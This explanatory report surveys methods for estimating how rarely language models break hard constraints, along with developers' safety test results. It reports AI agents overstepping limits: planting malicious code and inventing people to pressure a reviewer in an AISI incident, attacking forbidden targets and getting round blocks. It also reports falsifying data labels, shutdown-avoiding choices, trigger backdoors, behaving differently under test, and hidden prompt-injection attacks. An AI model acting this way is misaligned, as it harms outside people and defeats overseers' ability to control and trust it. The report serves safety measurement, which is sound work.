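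Failures are easier to search for if they have something in common. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that failures on school mathematics problems often do. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. The researchers took nine problem templates and changed the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures by gpt-oss-20b, a model with published weights, occurred when one of the fractions was 2/7.

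Their program learns such patterns as it goes. It draws problems at random, collects those the model gets wrong, and makes the names and numbers in them more likely in the next draw. After ten rounds, it estimates the failure rate by importance sampling. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, direct sampling needed 156 times as many runs for an equally precise estimate.

That was by far the largest saving; most savings were only a few-fold. It also depended on letting the model answer each problem 16 times and taking a majority vote, which removes random slips and leaves errors caused by particular problems. With four votes instead of 16, the saving on the same template almost disappeared. Despite the paper's title, most of the failure rates Kim and colleagues measured were 0.01% or more, at least ten times the five-nines level. Where a model made no mistakes at all, they give an upper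 limit of 0.00053%, based only on the number of error-free answers.

Violations of a trained constraint might cluster in a similar way, perhaps in one language or around one pathogen. If so, the program could help locate them. But it draws problems at random until the first failure, so it is no more efficient than random sampling when a constraint is so reliable that no violation appears in ten rounds.

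### Reaching a rare event in steps

Sequential conditioning replaces one very rare event with a series of fairly common ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used it in a program called RARETRAP to estimate how often a random prompt makes a model write an extremely long response. The procedure is as follows:

1. Send the model 1,000 random prompts and measure the length of each response.
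2. Keep the 100 prompts with the longest responses. The shortest of these responses sets a threshold that about one prompt in ten exceeds.
3. Make small random changes to the prompts that remain, and accept a change only if the new response is still above the threshold. Continue until there are 1,000 prompts again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new prompts until the threshold reaches the target length, then count how many responses in the current set meet the target.

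For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its "high" reasoning setting, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, on the way to a target of 20,000. The probability of reaching the target is the product of four larger ones:

P(at least 20,000) = P(at least 878) × P(at least 1,719, given at least 878) × P(at least 8,118, given at least 1,719) × P(at least 20,000, given at least 8,118)

= 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 3.35 × 10⁻⁴.

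The run used 3,700 prompts. Direct sampling with the same number would have produced about one response of that length, which is too few for a useful estimate.

| Model and reasoning setting | Target length in tokens | Estimated probability | Prompts used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 6,000 | 2.33 × 10⁻⁴ | 3,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 20,000 | 3.35 × 10⁻⁴ | 3,700 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 20,000 | 1.31 × 10⁻² | 1,900 |

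Nearly every GPT-5.4 response that reached the limit had no visible text because the model had used all its tokens on hidden reasoning. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the filter may explain part of that model's low figure.

RARETRAP needs only a model's responses, so outsiders can use it on commercial models whose weights are secret. But so far it has measured only runaway length and, on ten open models, repetition. A hard constraint, such as a ban on helping with weapons, would be more difficult to study this way. The steps work for length because a response of 2,000 tokens is closer to the target than one of 500. Refusals to help with a weapon have no obvious scale of this kind. If a judge scores almost all of them zero, the "top" 100 prompts in the first round are chosen arbitrarily from ties. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that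 ties can bias their estimates and that the program does not yet correct for them.

Even with a finer score, a search that makes small changes can miss violations unlike any it has already found. Yang and colleagues compared their method with one by Dorman and colleagues, which gradually changes a response to increase a score. The Dorman method found no occurrences of events with verified probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.

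The reference distribution in RARETRAP is also artificial. The program draws 200 random numbers and uses a second language model's table of tokens to turn them into a prompt 40 tokens long. Replacing the second model changed the estimates by a factor of up to 100. For Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B, the probability of an overlong response was 55% with prompts built from its own tokens and 0.9% with prompts built from a small Qwen model's tokens. The two figures do not conflict, because they are rates for different populations of prompts. Eshra and colleagues say the results are useful for comparing models on the same prompts but do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

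The paper compares RARETRAP with direct counts in four settings, with five runs in each. In all four, the average estimate fell within the 95% interval from the direct count. It claims accuracy only for the range of probabilities these comparisons cover. The theory also assumes that each prompt has a single fixed response, which was true of the open models under greedy decoding. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 used their providers' default random sampling, so the same prompt could produce a long response one time and a short one the next.

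### How low the checks go

The methods differ in what they treat as random, in the access they need and in how far researchers have checked them:

| Source | What is random | Access needed | Behaviour measured | Lowest rate checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | The response to a fixed prompt | Model weights | Harmful answers, flattery, invented facts | About 10⁻⁴, against 10,000 responses per prompt |
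| Yang and colleagues | The response to a fixed prompt | Model weights | Rare text events, such as particular tokens | 10⁻⁹, against independent estimates |
| Wu and Hilton | The prompt | Model weights | One chosen token | 10⁻⁹, against 4.3 billion direct runs |
| Kim and colleagues | The names and numbers in a problem, and the answers | Answers only | Wrong answers in mathematics | Mostly about 10⁻⁴ and above, by resampling stored answers |
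| Eshra and colleagues | The prompt | Responses only | Overlong or repetitive responses | Four comparisons with direct counts; the lowest estimate for a commercial model is 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

Angell and colleagues are the only ones in the table who measured harmful answers, and they checked only down to rates of about 10⁻⁴. They didn't test models that reason before answering or conversations with more than one turn, though they describe how to extend the method to both.

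The checks at 10⁻⁹ used small models and events that a program can recognise without error. A similar check on a large model's refusals would take billions of full responses and a judge with almost no false alarms. Nobody has published one, so an estimate of 10⁻⁹ for a large model would depend on the assumption that the method works as well on full responses as it did on single tokens.

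## Extrapolating from small tests to large deployments

Even an efficient estimate describes only the prompts tested. A developer may test 1,000 prompts and then release the model to users who send a billion a day, some of which will be worse than any of the 1,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to forecast how much worse those prompts will be. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

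The method uses information that a count of violations discards. A model may refuse two prompts when a tester tries each once, even if its chance of violating the prohibition is one in a thousand on the first and one in a trillion on the second. If the highest of these probabilities rises steadily as more prompts are tested, the developer can extrapolate the trend to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

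### Fitting a line to the worst prompts

The forecast takes five steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate, for each, the fraction S of all prompts that score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest score stands for about 1 prompt in 1,000 and the tenth highest for about 1 in 100.
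4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer.
5. For a deployment of n prompts, find the score at which S = 1/n and convert it back to a probability:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) ÷ a

p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

(The paper prints the first formula with the wrong sign for b.) Combining the two formulas shows that −ln p(n) is proportional to n^(1/a), so if p is written as a power of ten, each tenfold increase in n shrinks the exponent by the same fraction.

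For example, suppose that the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third, and the forecast assumes that it will keep shrinking by a third:

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Probability for the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
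| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 1.19 | 6.5% |

The double logarithm in the score keeps the forecast below 100%. A straight line through the exponents would go from 6 to 4 to 2 to 0, which would predict a certain violation for the worst prompt in 100,000 and a probability above 100% beyond that.

A developer with a hard constraint also wants to know the chance of at least one violation when users send each prompt once. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk:

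P(at least one violation) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

For 100,000 prompts on the line in the example, the probability of at least one violation is about 12%. This is seven times the probability for the worst prompt alone, because many slightly less dangerous prompts add to it. After 1,000 clean tests, the rule of three gives a much looser limit of 3 violations in 1,000 uses, or 300 in 100,000. The forecast is more precise partly because it uses the measured probabilities and partly because it assumes that the line continues.

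### Why the line might be straight

The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. Its central theorem covers a wide range of distributions. As the number of independent draws from one of them grows, the distribution of the largest draw, suitably rescaled, approaches one of three shapes. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the probability of exceeding a value x is

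S(x) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)) ≈ e^(−(x − μ)/β),

where μ and β set its position and width. The approximation holds when S is small. Taking logarithms gives ln S(x) ≈ −(x − μ)/β, which is a straight line.

Jones and colleagues give only an informal reason for expecting the Gumbel shape. Drawing more prompts and keeping the worst resembles optimisation, and researchers have found that a language model's prediction error falls as a power law with longer training. Jones and colleagues expected the worst prompt to follow a similar law.

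The theorem does not guarantee a straight line at the sizes that matter. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) points out that scores that follow a bell curve also approach the Gumbel shape, but their line keeps bending. The forecast is too high if high scores thin out faster than the line implies, and too low if they thin out more slowly.

### Forecasts of dangerous answers

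Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the answer. The researchers removed any prompt that already contained the answer's key word. They studied Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models, which had not yet been trained to refuse.

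A useful answer can take too many forms for anyone to add up all their probabilities, so the researchers used three proxies:

- **A fixed sentence.** They computed the probability of one particular sentence that contains the answer. This takes a single run of the model but ignores every other wording.
- **A key word.** They computed the probability of the most informative word in that sentence, given the words before it. This is just as cheap, but it is realistic only if an attacker can write the beginning of the model's response.
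- **Sampled responses.** They drew many responses to each prompt and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. This comes closest to the real question and costs the most, though a response can contain the word without being useful.

Most of the experiments used the first two. The researchers divided the prompts into small test sets and much larger "deployment" sets, made a forecast from each test set and compared it with the deployment set. As a baseline, they also used what they call the log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and extrapolates from it.

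When they forecast the worst of 90,000 prompts from a test of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. In the wider test, with 100 to 1,000 test prompts and 10,000 to 90,000 deployment prompts, 72% were. The typical errors for a fixed sentence or key word were:

| What they forecast | Proxy | Error of the fitted line | Error of the log-normal method |
|---|---|---|---|
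| Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | Fixed sentence | Factor of 47 | Factor of 235 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | Key word | Factor of 6 | Factor of 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one violation | Fixed sentence | Factor of 19 | Factor of 330 |

The average error was a factor of 47, even though 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Some of these errors hardly matter, because the probabilities in the experiment went down to around 10⁻⁴⁰. But a developer who makes a single forecast can't tell whether it is one of the bad ones.

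For a prohibition, an underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate. The fitted line underestimated the worst probability in 34% of cases, and the log-normal method did so in 72%. The log-normal method does badly because ordinary prompts determine the shape of its bell curve, and they provide little information about the worst prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum found a reason the line tends to overestimate. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as one that about 1 prompt in 1,000 would reach. Because of chance, the score is on average rarer than that, which tilts the line and makes the forecast too high. They add that the overestimate is not a reliable safety margin, because its size depends on the model and the test.

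The forecasts from sampled responses were more accurate but extrapolated over a shorter range. Jones and colleagues drew 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and 500 per prompt for some substances. The forecast for the worst prompt was typically off by a factor of 1.5. When a deployment prompt reached a probability of 50% but no test prompt did, the forecast also passed 50% three times out of four. But with so few responses per prompt, the experiment could hardly detect probabilities below a few in a thousand, so it tested forecasts of jailbreaks that work fairly often, not of violations that happen once in a million responses.

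Forecasts on real prompts were less reassuring. Schwarzer and Niekum used prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The method underestimated this probability for the worst prompt in all eleven models they tested, which had published weights and ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was more than 60 times too low. This shows that a forecast can fail even when the deployment is only about eight times the size of the test, although an offensive first word is not a violation of a hard constraint.

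### Forecasts of misaligned choices

Jones and colleagues also applied the method to actions a developer would not want an AI system to choose. A model wrote about 100,000 sets of standing instructions, each of which gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a job and a personality, such as a patient medical assistant. Under these instructions, Claude answered two-option multiple-choice questions. The 107 questions covered seeking power, avoiding shutdown, and copying itself or important data elsewhere. In one, a government agency asks for help, and Claude can either analyse existing policies or write new ones that reshape how the agency governs.

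The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. An error of 0.05 could mean a forecast of 0.60 when the true probability was 0.65. A developer most needs a forecast when no instructions in the test made the misaligned choice more than 50% likely, and in those cases the errors were 0.14 and 0.18 respectively. The two methods did about equally well for sets of ten questions taken together.

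An average error of 0.05 is small for a choice that a model makes half the time, but too large to tell a rate of one in a thousand from one in a billion. The researchers also caution that a model's answers to artificial multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

### Predicting unseen rewordings

Fixed sentences and key words are crude measures of harm, and Angell and colleagues replaced them with importance-sampling estimates of the probability of any harmful answer. They then used these to predict the worst case among new prompts. If F(τ) is the fraction of prompts with an elicitation probability of at most τ, then

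P(worst of n new prompts is above τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

If 1 in 1,000 test prompts is above τ, for instance, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts is above it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Angell and colleagues applied this to their 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests, putting 30% in a test set and 70% in a deployment set. The predictions from the test set closely matched the results in the deployment set.

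This task was much easier than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and because the split was random, nearly every request had rewordings in both. Angell and colleagues present the prediction as an application of extreme value theory, but they took F directly from the test results and did not fit a line or any of the three limiting shapes. F therefore equals 1 above the level of the worst test prompt, so the formula gives a probability of zero for anything worse, however many prompts users send. Better elicitation probabilities could still improve the fitted line, and Angell and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

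### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Another kind of extrapolation keeps the prompt fixed and changes the model. Developers usually have less safe variants of a model, in which violations are common. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri measure how often violations occur in a series of blends between such a variant and the original model, then extend the trend to the original. Importance sampling also uses a less safe variant, but as a substitute for the original, and corrects for the difference between them.

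At each step, the program mixes the two models' scores for the next token and draws the token from the result:

mixed score = α × original score + (1 − α) × variant score

At α = 0 this is the variant, and at α = 1 it is the original. The procedure then has three steps:

1. Start at α = 0.95 and move towards the variant in steps of 0.05, drawing ten responses at each, until at least half of them comply with the harmful request.
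2. Go back towards the original, drawing up to 100 responses at each step, until none complies.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extend it to α = 1.

Suppose the violation rate is 32% at α = 0.70, 10% at 0.75, 3.2% at 0.80 and 1% at 0.85. The rate falls by a factor of about 3.2 at each step, so extrapolating three more steps gives 0.03% at α = 1. A direct sample of 1,000 responses from the original model would probably contain no violations.

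Pernice and Aranguri tested this on Qwen 3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with 200 harmful requests from the public HarmBench collection. They divided the requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100 into those with at least one harmful answer in 100,000 responses and those with none, and measured how well each method told the two groups apart. Their method did as well as direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses. It also did better than importance sampling, though they used the less safe variant without the tuning that Angell and colleagues apply to their substitute.

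The saving therefore applies to sorting prompts into more and less dangerous ones. A method can sort them correctly even if all its estimates are ten times too low. The sorting also depends on a language model to judge the responses. Across 100,000 responses, even very rare false alarms could put many safe prompts into the wrong group.

The straight line was observed in one pair of models, and Pernice and Aranguri accept that it may not hold elsewhere. Like importance sampling, the method could also miss a kind of violation that the variant doesn't produce more often than the original does. Suppose that in the example above, every blend, including the original model, also gives a harmful answer disguised as fiction in 0.1% of its responses. That would raise the measured rates by at most 0.1 percentage points, too little to notice in 100 responses. But the original's true rate would be 0.13%,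 more than four times the estimate.

Pernice and Aranguri suggest that the same procedure could work for a complete safety test with many prompts or long conversations, but they have not tried this. They also argue that the regularity Jones and colleagues found may have more to do with the set of prompts than with the model. A forecast based on that regularity works only if the prompts after release resemble those in the test.

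### How far the line can reach

Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three powers of ten, because a longer check would have needed millions or billions of prompts. Forecasting from a test of 1,000 prompts to a deployment of a billion spans six powers of ten. They argue that this is only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot.

Chance differences in the test affect the forecast more the further the line is extended. Consider a very safe model for which the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻¹² and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻¹¹. A line through these points gives 3 × 10⁻⁷ for the worst prompt in a billion. If one unlucky draw had raised the second figure to 10⁻¹⁰, the forecast would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴, or 1,500 times as high. Fitting the line to ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it. The method also gives no margin of error, which its developers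 leave to future work, so the forecast is a best guess, not an upper limit.

### Different prompts and persistent users

The forecast assumes that prompts after release come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues hope developers can achieve this by testing on past conversations or running a small trial before release. They did not study what happens when the assumption fails.

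Damage to the forecast is limited if the kinds of prompts at the top of the line only become more common after release. If they become ten times as common, the worst in 100,000 will be as bad as the worst in a million would have been. In the first example, this raises the probability from 1.7% to 6.5%. A new kind of prompt can do much more damage. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, a small model was told never to reveal a password, and prompts from several families tried to extract it. When they made the forecast from the mildest family alone, the squared error rose by a factor of 4.5. They also proved that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough. Comparing ordinary prompts before and after release therefore can't confirm that the forecast still applies.

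In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a model wrote all the prompts in advance and never saw how the tested model responded. A real attacker can read each refusal and reword the request, so the attacker's prompts are not a random sample. The attacker can also keep sending a prompt that comes close to working. A prompt with a 1.7% chance of success per attempt has about an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, but the forecast for 100,000 prompts counted such a prompt as a single attempt.

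### A rare trigger

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. The prediction would fail if a hot spring fed the lake from below, because the shallow measurements would be the same with or without the spring.

A trained constraint could have an exception of this kind. Take the very safe model again, and add a trigger that appears in 1 prompt in 10 million and makes the model break its constraint 90% of the time. The trigger has no effect on any other prompt. The forecast comes from a test of 1,000 prompts:

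| Number of prompts | Chance that at least one contains the trigger | Forecast for the worst prompt | Expected violations from the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 0.01% | 10⁻¹¹ (measured) | 0.00009 |
| 1 million | 9.5% | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.09 |
| 10 million | 63% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.9 |
| 100 million | 99.995% | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 9 |
| 1 billion | Almost 100% | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 90 |

In 9,999 tests out of 10,000, no prompt contains the trigger, so the ten highest scores and the fitted line are the same as if the trigger did not exist. The forecast then puts the chance of even one violation in a billion prompts below 1 in 1,000, although there would be about 90 violations. The developer would have no warning from the test, since the points might lie perfectly on the line. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of these violations, the developer would have to test about 33 million random prompts,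 as the rule of three also requires.

A more sophisticated curve would not help because, as Schwarzer and Niekum point out, no forecast based only on common prompts can succeed if their scores carry little information about the rare ones. The method works better when weaker versions of the trigger slightly raise the probability of a violation, since they will push up some of the test scores and the line may reflect this. Many jailbreaks probably work this way, because a partly successful wording often has variants that work slightly better or slightly worse.

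Other exceptions may have no weaker versions. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A test on ordinary prompts in 2026 would never include the trigger, but almost every prompt in 2032 might. A dishonest developer could also plant an exception, as in the theorem on undetectable backdoors.

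Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split a large collection of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, and train the model to reduce the error in forecasting from the first to the second. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut the squared error by a factor of about 3. They warn that the model may learn to lower its scores without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply, where the score doesn't count it. A check of longer replies from two larger models found no such leaks. The training also needs examples of the rare prompts, and the researchers tested it only on kinds of prompts used in training, so they have not shown that it helps with a trigger nobody thought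 to include.

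## How developers test their models' absolute prohibitions

Developers report their safety tests in system cards, long documents that they publish alongside major new models. Many of these tests use scenarios designed to tempt the model into breaking a rule, so the results don't describe ordinary use. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish documents that set out how their models should behave. Anthropic's document, Claude's constitution, includes rules that the company calls hard constraints. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec.

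### Scores for following a constitution

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes a test of how closely the model follows its constitution. (The two are the same model. Fable 5, the public version, has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity.) The test had three steps:

1. Anthropic picked 40 areas in which the constitution asks for something different from what a generic well-behaved model would do.
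2. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, received a description of each area and invented scenarios that forced the tested model to choose between the two. This produced about 25 conversations per area, or 1,000 in total.
3. Opus 4.7 also scored every conversation on 15 dimensions, from −3 for a clear violation to +3 for complete alignment. A score of 0 meant that the conversation did not involve that dimension or that the response was competent but unremarkable.

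Anthropic charts models' average scores, with 95% intervals, on 15 dimensions. One of these, "hard constraints", measures whether a model consistently refuses to cross clearly defined boundaries, however the request is framed. Mythos 5 was the best model or statistically tied with the best on every dimension. Anthropic does not state how many conversations broke a hard constraint.

An average score can hide a violation. If 999 conversations score +2 and one scores −3, the average is 1.995, compared with 2 if every conversation had scored +2. A developer would not notice that difference in a chart, but a single clear violation shows that the model does not always keep the constraint.

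If all 1,000 conversations had tested a hard constraint and the model had never broken it, the violation rate in such conversations could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, by the rule of three. The real test is weaker evidence, because many of the 40 areas concern other matters, such as the quality of the model's help. The 25 conversations in each area also start from the same instructions, although Anthropic says they diverge quickly. If they didn't diverge, the test would amount to 40 independent results, and the upper bound on the violation rate would be about 7%.

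The choice of areas may also leave out the most obvious cases, such as an open request for a biological weapon, because a generic well-behaved model would refuse those just as the constitution requires. The same model wrote the scenarios and judged the results, so if it doesn't recognise some kind of violation, it could fail both to test for it and to flag it. Anthropic accepts that a model that reasons like its judge may receive undeserved credit, but does not think this explains much of Mythos 5's score.

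Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5's adherence to the constitution as "particularly high". In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that the model did better than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons, but does not give the number of conversations or the rate. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores so far on a broader test with thousands of simulated scenarios, which now includes impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents.

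Anthropic also asks its models what they think of the constitution. It reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was the first model to criticise the rule that it must keep hard constraints even when it considers them unethical. Criticising the rule does not break it, but a hard constraint has to hold even when the model finds the arguments against it convincing.

### Zeros without a number of runs

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company trained Astra on many worked examples of how the Model Spec applies. The alignment section reports tests of particular kinds of rule-breaking, and Astra scored zero on several of them. The section does not give an overall rate of compliance with the Model Spec.

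In one test, a second model had just blocked one of Astra's commands and told it not to try anything similar. Astra never tried to get around the block, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 5% of runs. Another test gave the models extremely hard hacking exercises, with an easier target nearby that they had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none.

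OpenAI does not name the judge or say how many runs each test had, but the percentages imply a minimum. Astra solved the hacking exercise legitimately in 1.3% of runs, which requires at least 75 runs, because one success in fewer would round to a higher figure. If there were only 75 runs, Astra's true attack rate could still be as high as 4%, even though it attacked in none of them. In the first test, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a gap in the blocking system in 0.3% of runs, which requires at least 286. If Astra also had only 286 runs, its true rate of trying to get round the block could still be about 1%.

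Outside testers did publish their counts. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models and checked whether it falsified data labels. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested whether Astra would attack outside organisations during simulated hacking exercises. OpenAI includes both sets of results in the card:

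| Test of Astra | Tester | Runs | Violations | 95% limits on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting round a blocked command | OpenAI | Not stated | 0 | At most about 1%, if it had as many runs as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Attacking a forbidden target | OpenAI | Not stated | 0 | At most about 4% |
| Getting round a warning or access error | OpenAI | Not stated | 19% of runs | Unknown |
| Falsifying data labels | Apollo Research | 10,000 | 17 | 0.10% to 0.27% |
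| Falsifying data labels, after an explanation of the harm | Apollo Research | 20,000 | 0 | At most 0.015% |
| Attacking outside targets, with no rule about the internet | AISI | 499 | 60 | 9% to 15% |
| Attacking outside targets, with internet use more explicitly forbidden | AISI | 500 | 2 | 0.05% to 1.4% |

The limits are calculations from the published figures. They treat the runs as independent.

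Apollo's zero is the strongest in the table because it comes from 20,000 runs. But those runs all used one simulated task, and Astra falsified labels in that task when the prompt did not explain the harm. A zero on one test also implies little about another. In the third row, Astra never tried to get round the blocked command, but it looked for a way round in 19% of runs when the obstacle was a warning or an access error.

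A reported zero can also be due to luck. In OpenAI's tests of office work, Astra disrupted a service in 0.0% of cases when it had no instructions about when to ask for confirmation, and in 0.3% of cases when it had them. The instructions should make the model more careful, so the difference is probably due to chance.

Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a statement that finding no failures in these tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

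### Searching for a violation

Testers also search for prompts that make a model break a constraint, a practice known as red-teaming. They can read each refusal and try a different prompt. One success, however unusual the prompt, refutes the claim that the model never breaks the constraint.

A failed search is harder to interpret. Suppose that experts try 5,000 prompts and the model refuses every time. If the prompts were a random sample of some population, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 6 in 10,000 on the violation rate for that population. But the experts chose each prompt based on earlier failures, so their prompts don't represent what anyone else would send. The result therefore doesn't provide a violation rate for users or for other attackers, who may have ideas that the experts lacked.

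What a failed search does provide is evidence about whether the model has a weakness that such experts could find. Its strength depends on how likely they were to succeed if a weakness existed. For example, suppose that a developer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance of such a weakness. If the experts would find it 80% of the time, their failure lowers that chance to

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%.

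Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its model has a weakness that could make it break the prohibition. If experts attacking the model would find such a weakness only 20% of the time, a failed search lowers that chance only to 44%. The developer can estimate the experts' success rate by having them attack a model with known weaknesses, though they may be worse at finding new kinds.

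OpenAI reports two kinds of adversarial tests of Astra, both run without the filters that protect the public version. The first used a fixed set of prompts about biological, violent and cybersecurity risks, which attacker models had written to defeat earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that was not used in Astra's training, to check whether Astra had merely learned to resist the attackers that were. Astra refused a high proportion of the prompts, but the test favours Astra because nobody had adapted the prompts to it.

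In the second test, the attacker adapts to the model's answers over several turns. OpenAI gives the attacker n attempts, and the model passes only if it withstands all of them. This comes closer to testing an absolute prohibition than an average success rate does, because even a small failure rate per attempt can make at least one failure likely over many attempts. On a related test, in which users tried to override higher-priority instructions, Astra resisted 99.99% of attacks. At that rate, an attacker with 10,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

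An outside company, Gray Swan, found a similar effect when it hid malicious instructions in material that Astra read while working. Using 1,810 selected attacks, it estimated that at least one attack would succeed within 15 attempts in 8.5% of scenarios for Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These attacks aimed at harms such as data theft, not weapons.

Anthropic's conclusions about expert attacks are mostly qualitative. In June it judged that breaking Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards was extremely difficult "though not impossible". In September it said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Opus 5.5, which does not rule out less serious ones. Both conclusions concern safeguards that include separate classifiers, so they do not show how well the trained model would resist attacks on its own.

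The time available limits any search. Apollo had three days with Astra and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them.

### 122 runs with the filters off

In July 2026, an ordinary test of hacking ability turned into a real incident. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a challenge on simulated computer networks 122 times across seven models. It had switched off the developers' cybersecurity classifiers and allowed access to the open internet to find the limits of what the models could do. Neither condition reflects how the public uses these models.

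On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. They found that an agent had tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who reviewed it. The volunteer rejected the code. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour, and its investigation found no evidence of real-world harm.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet, 19 actions in all. Two of those actions came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 from Mythos 5, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5:

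| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4% to 15% |

The intervals are probably too narrow, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without leaving the permitted area. Agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the information they needed, so the mistake does not explain all the misbehavior.

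It isn't clear that any agent broke a stated hard constraint. AISI had not forbidden the agents from using the internet or deceiving people. It assessed the 19 actions by their potential to cause harm, not against Claude's constitution or the Model Spec. Planting malicious code in public software might break a rule against destructive cyberattacks, depending on the wording of the rule and the damage the code could do.

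AISI later based a test of Astra on cases of this kind, using simulated outside systems. The results suggest that an explicit rule makes attacks much rarer but does not eliminate them. Astra attacked outside targets in 12% of runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 0.4% when they forbade it more explicitly. The rule was part of the prompt, however, and a trained constraint might hold better or worse.

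### Models that recognise a test

All these results could mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model keeps a constraint whenever it suspects a test but breaks it in 1 in 1,000 other cases. If the model recognises every test, the developer will see no violations, however many tests they run.

If it recognises only a share a of the tests, the remaining tests still provide evidence, and the upper bound after n clean tests becomes

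3 ÷ [n × (1 − a)].

For 20,000 clean runs, the bound is 1.5 in 10,000 if the model never recognises a test, 3 in 10,000 if it recognises half of them and 150 in 10,000 if it recognises 99%.

Apollo Research and OpenAI reported causal evidence in September 2025 that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being evaluated.

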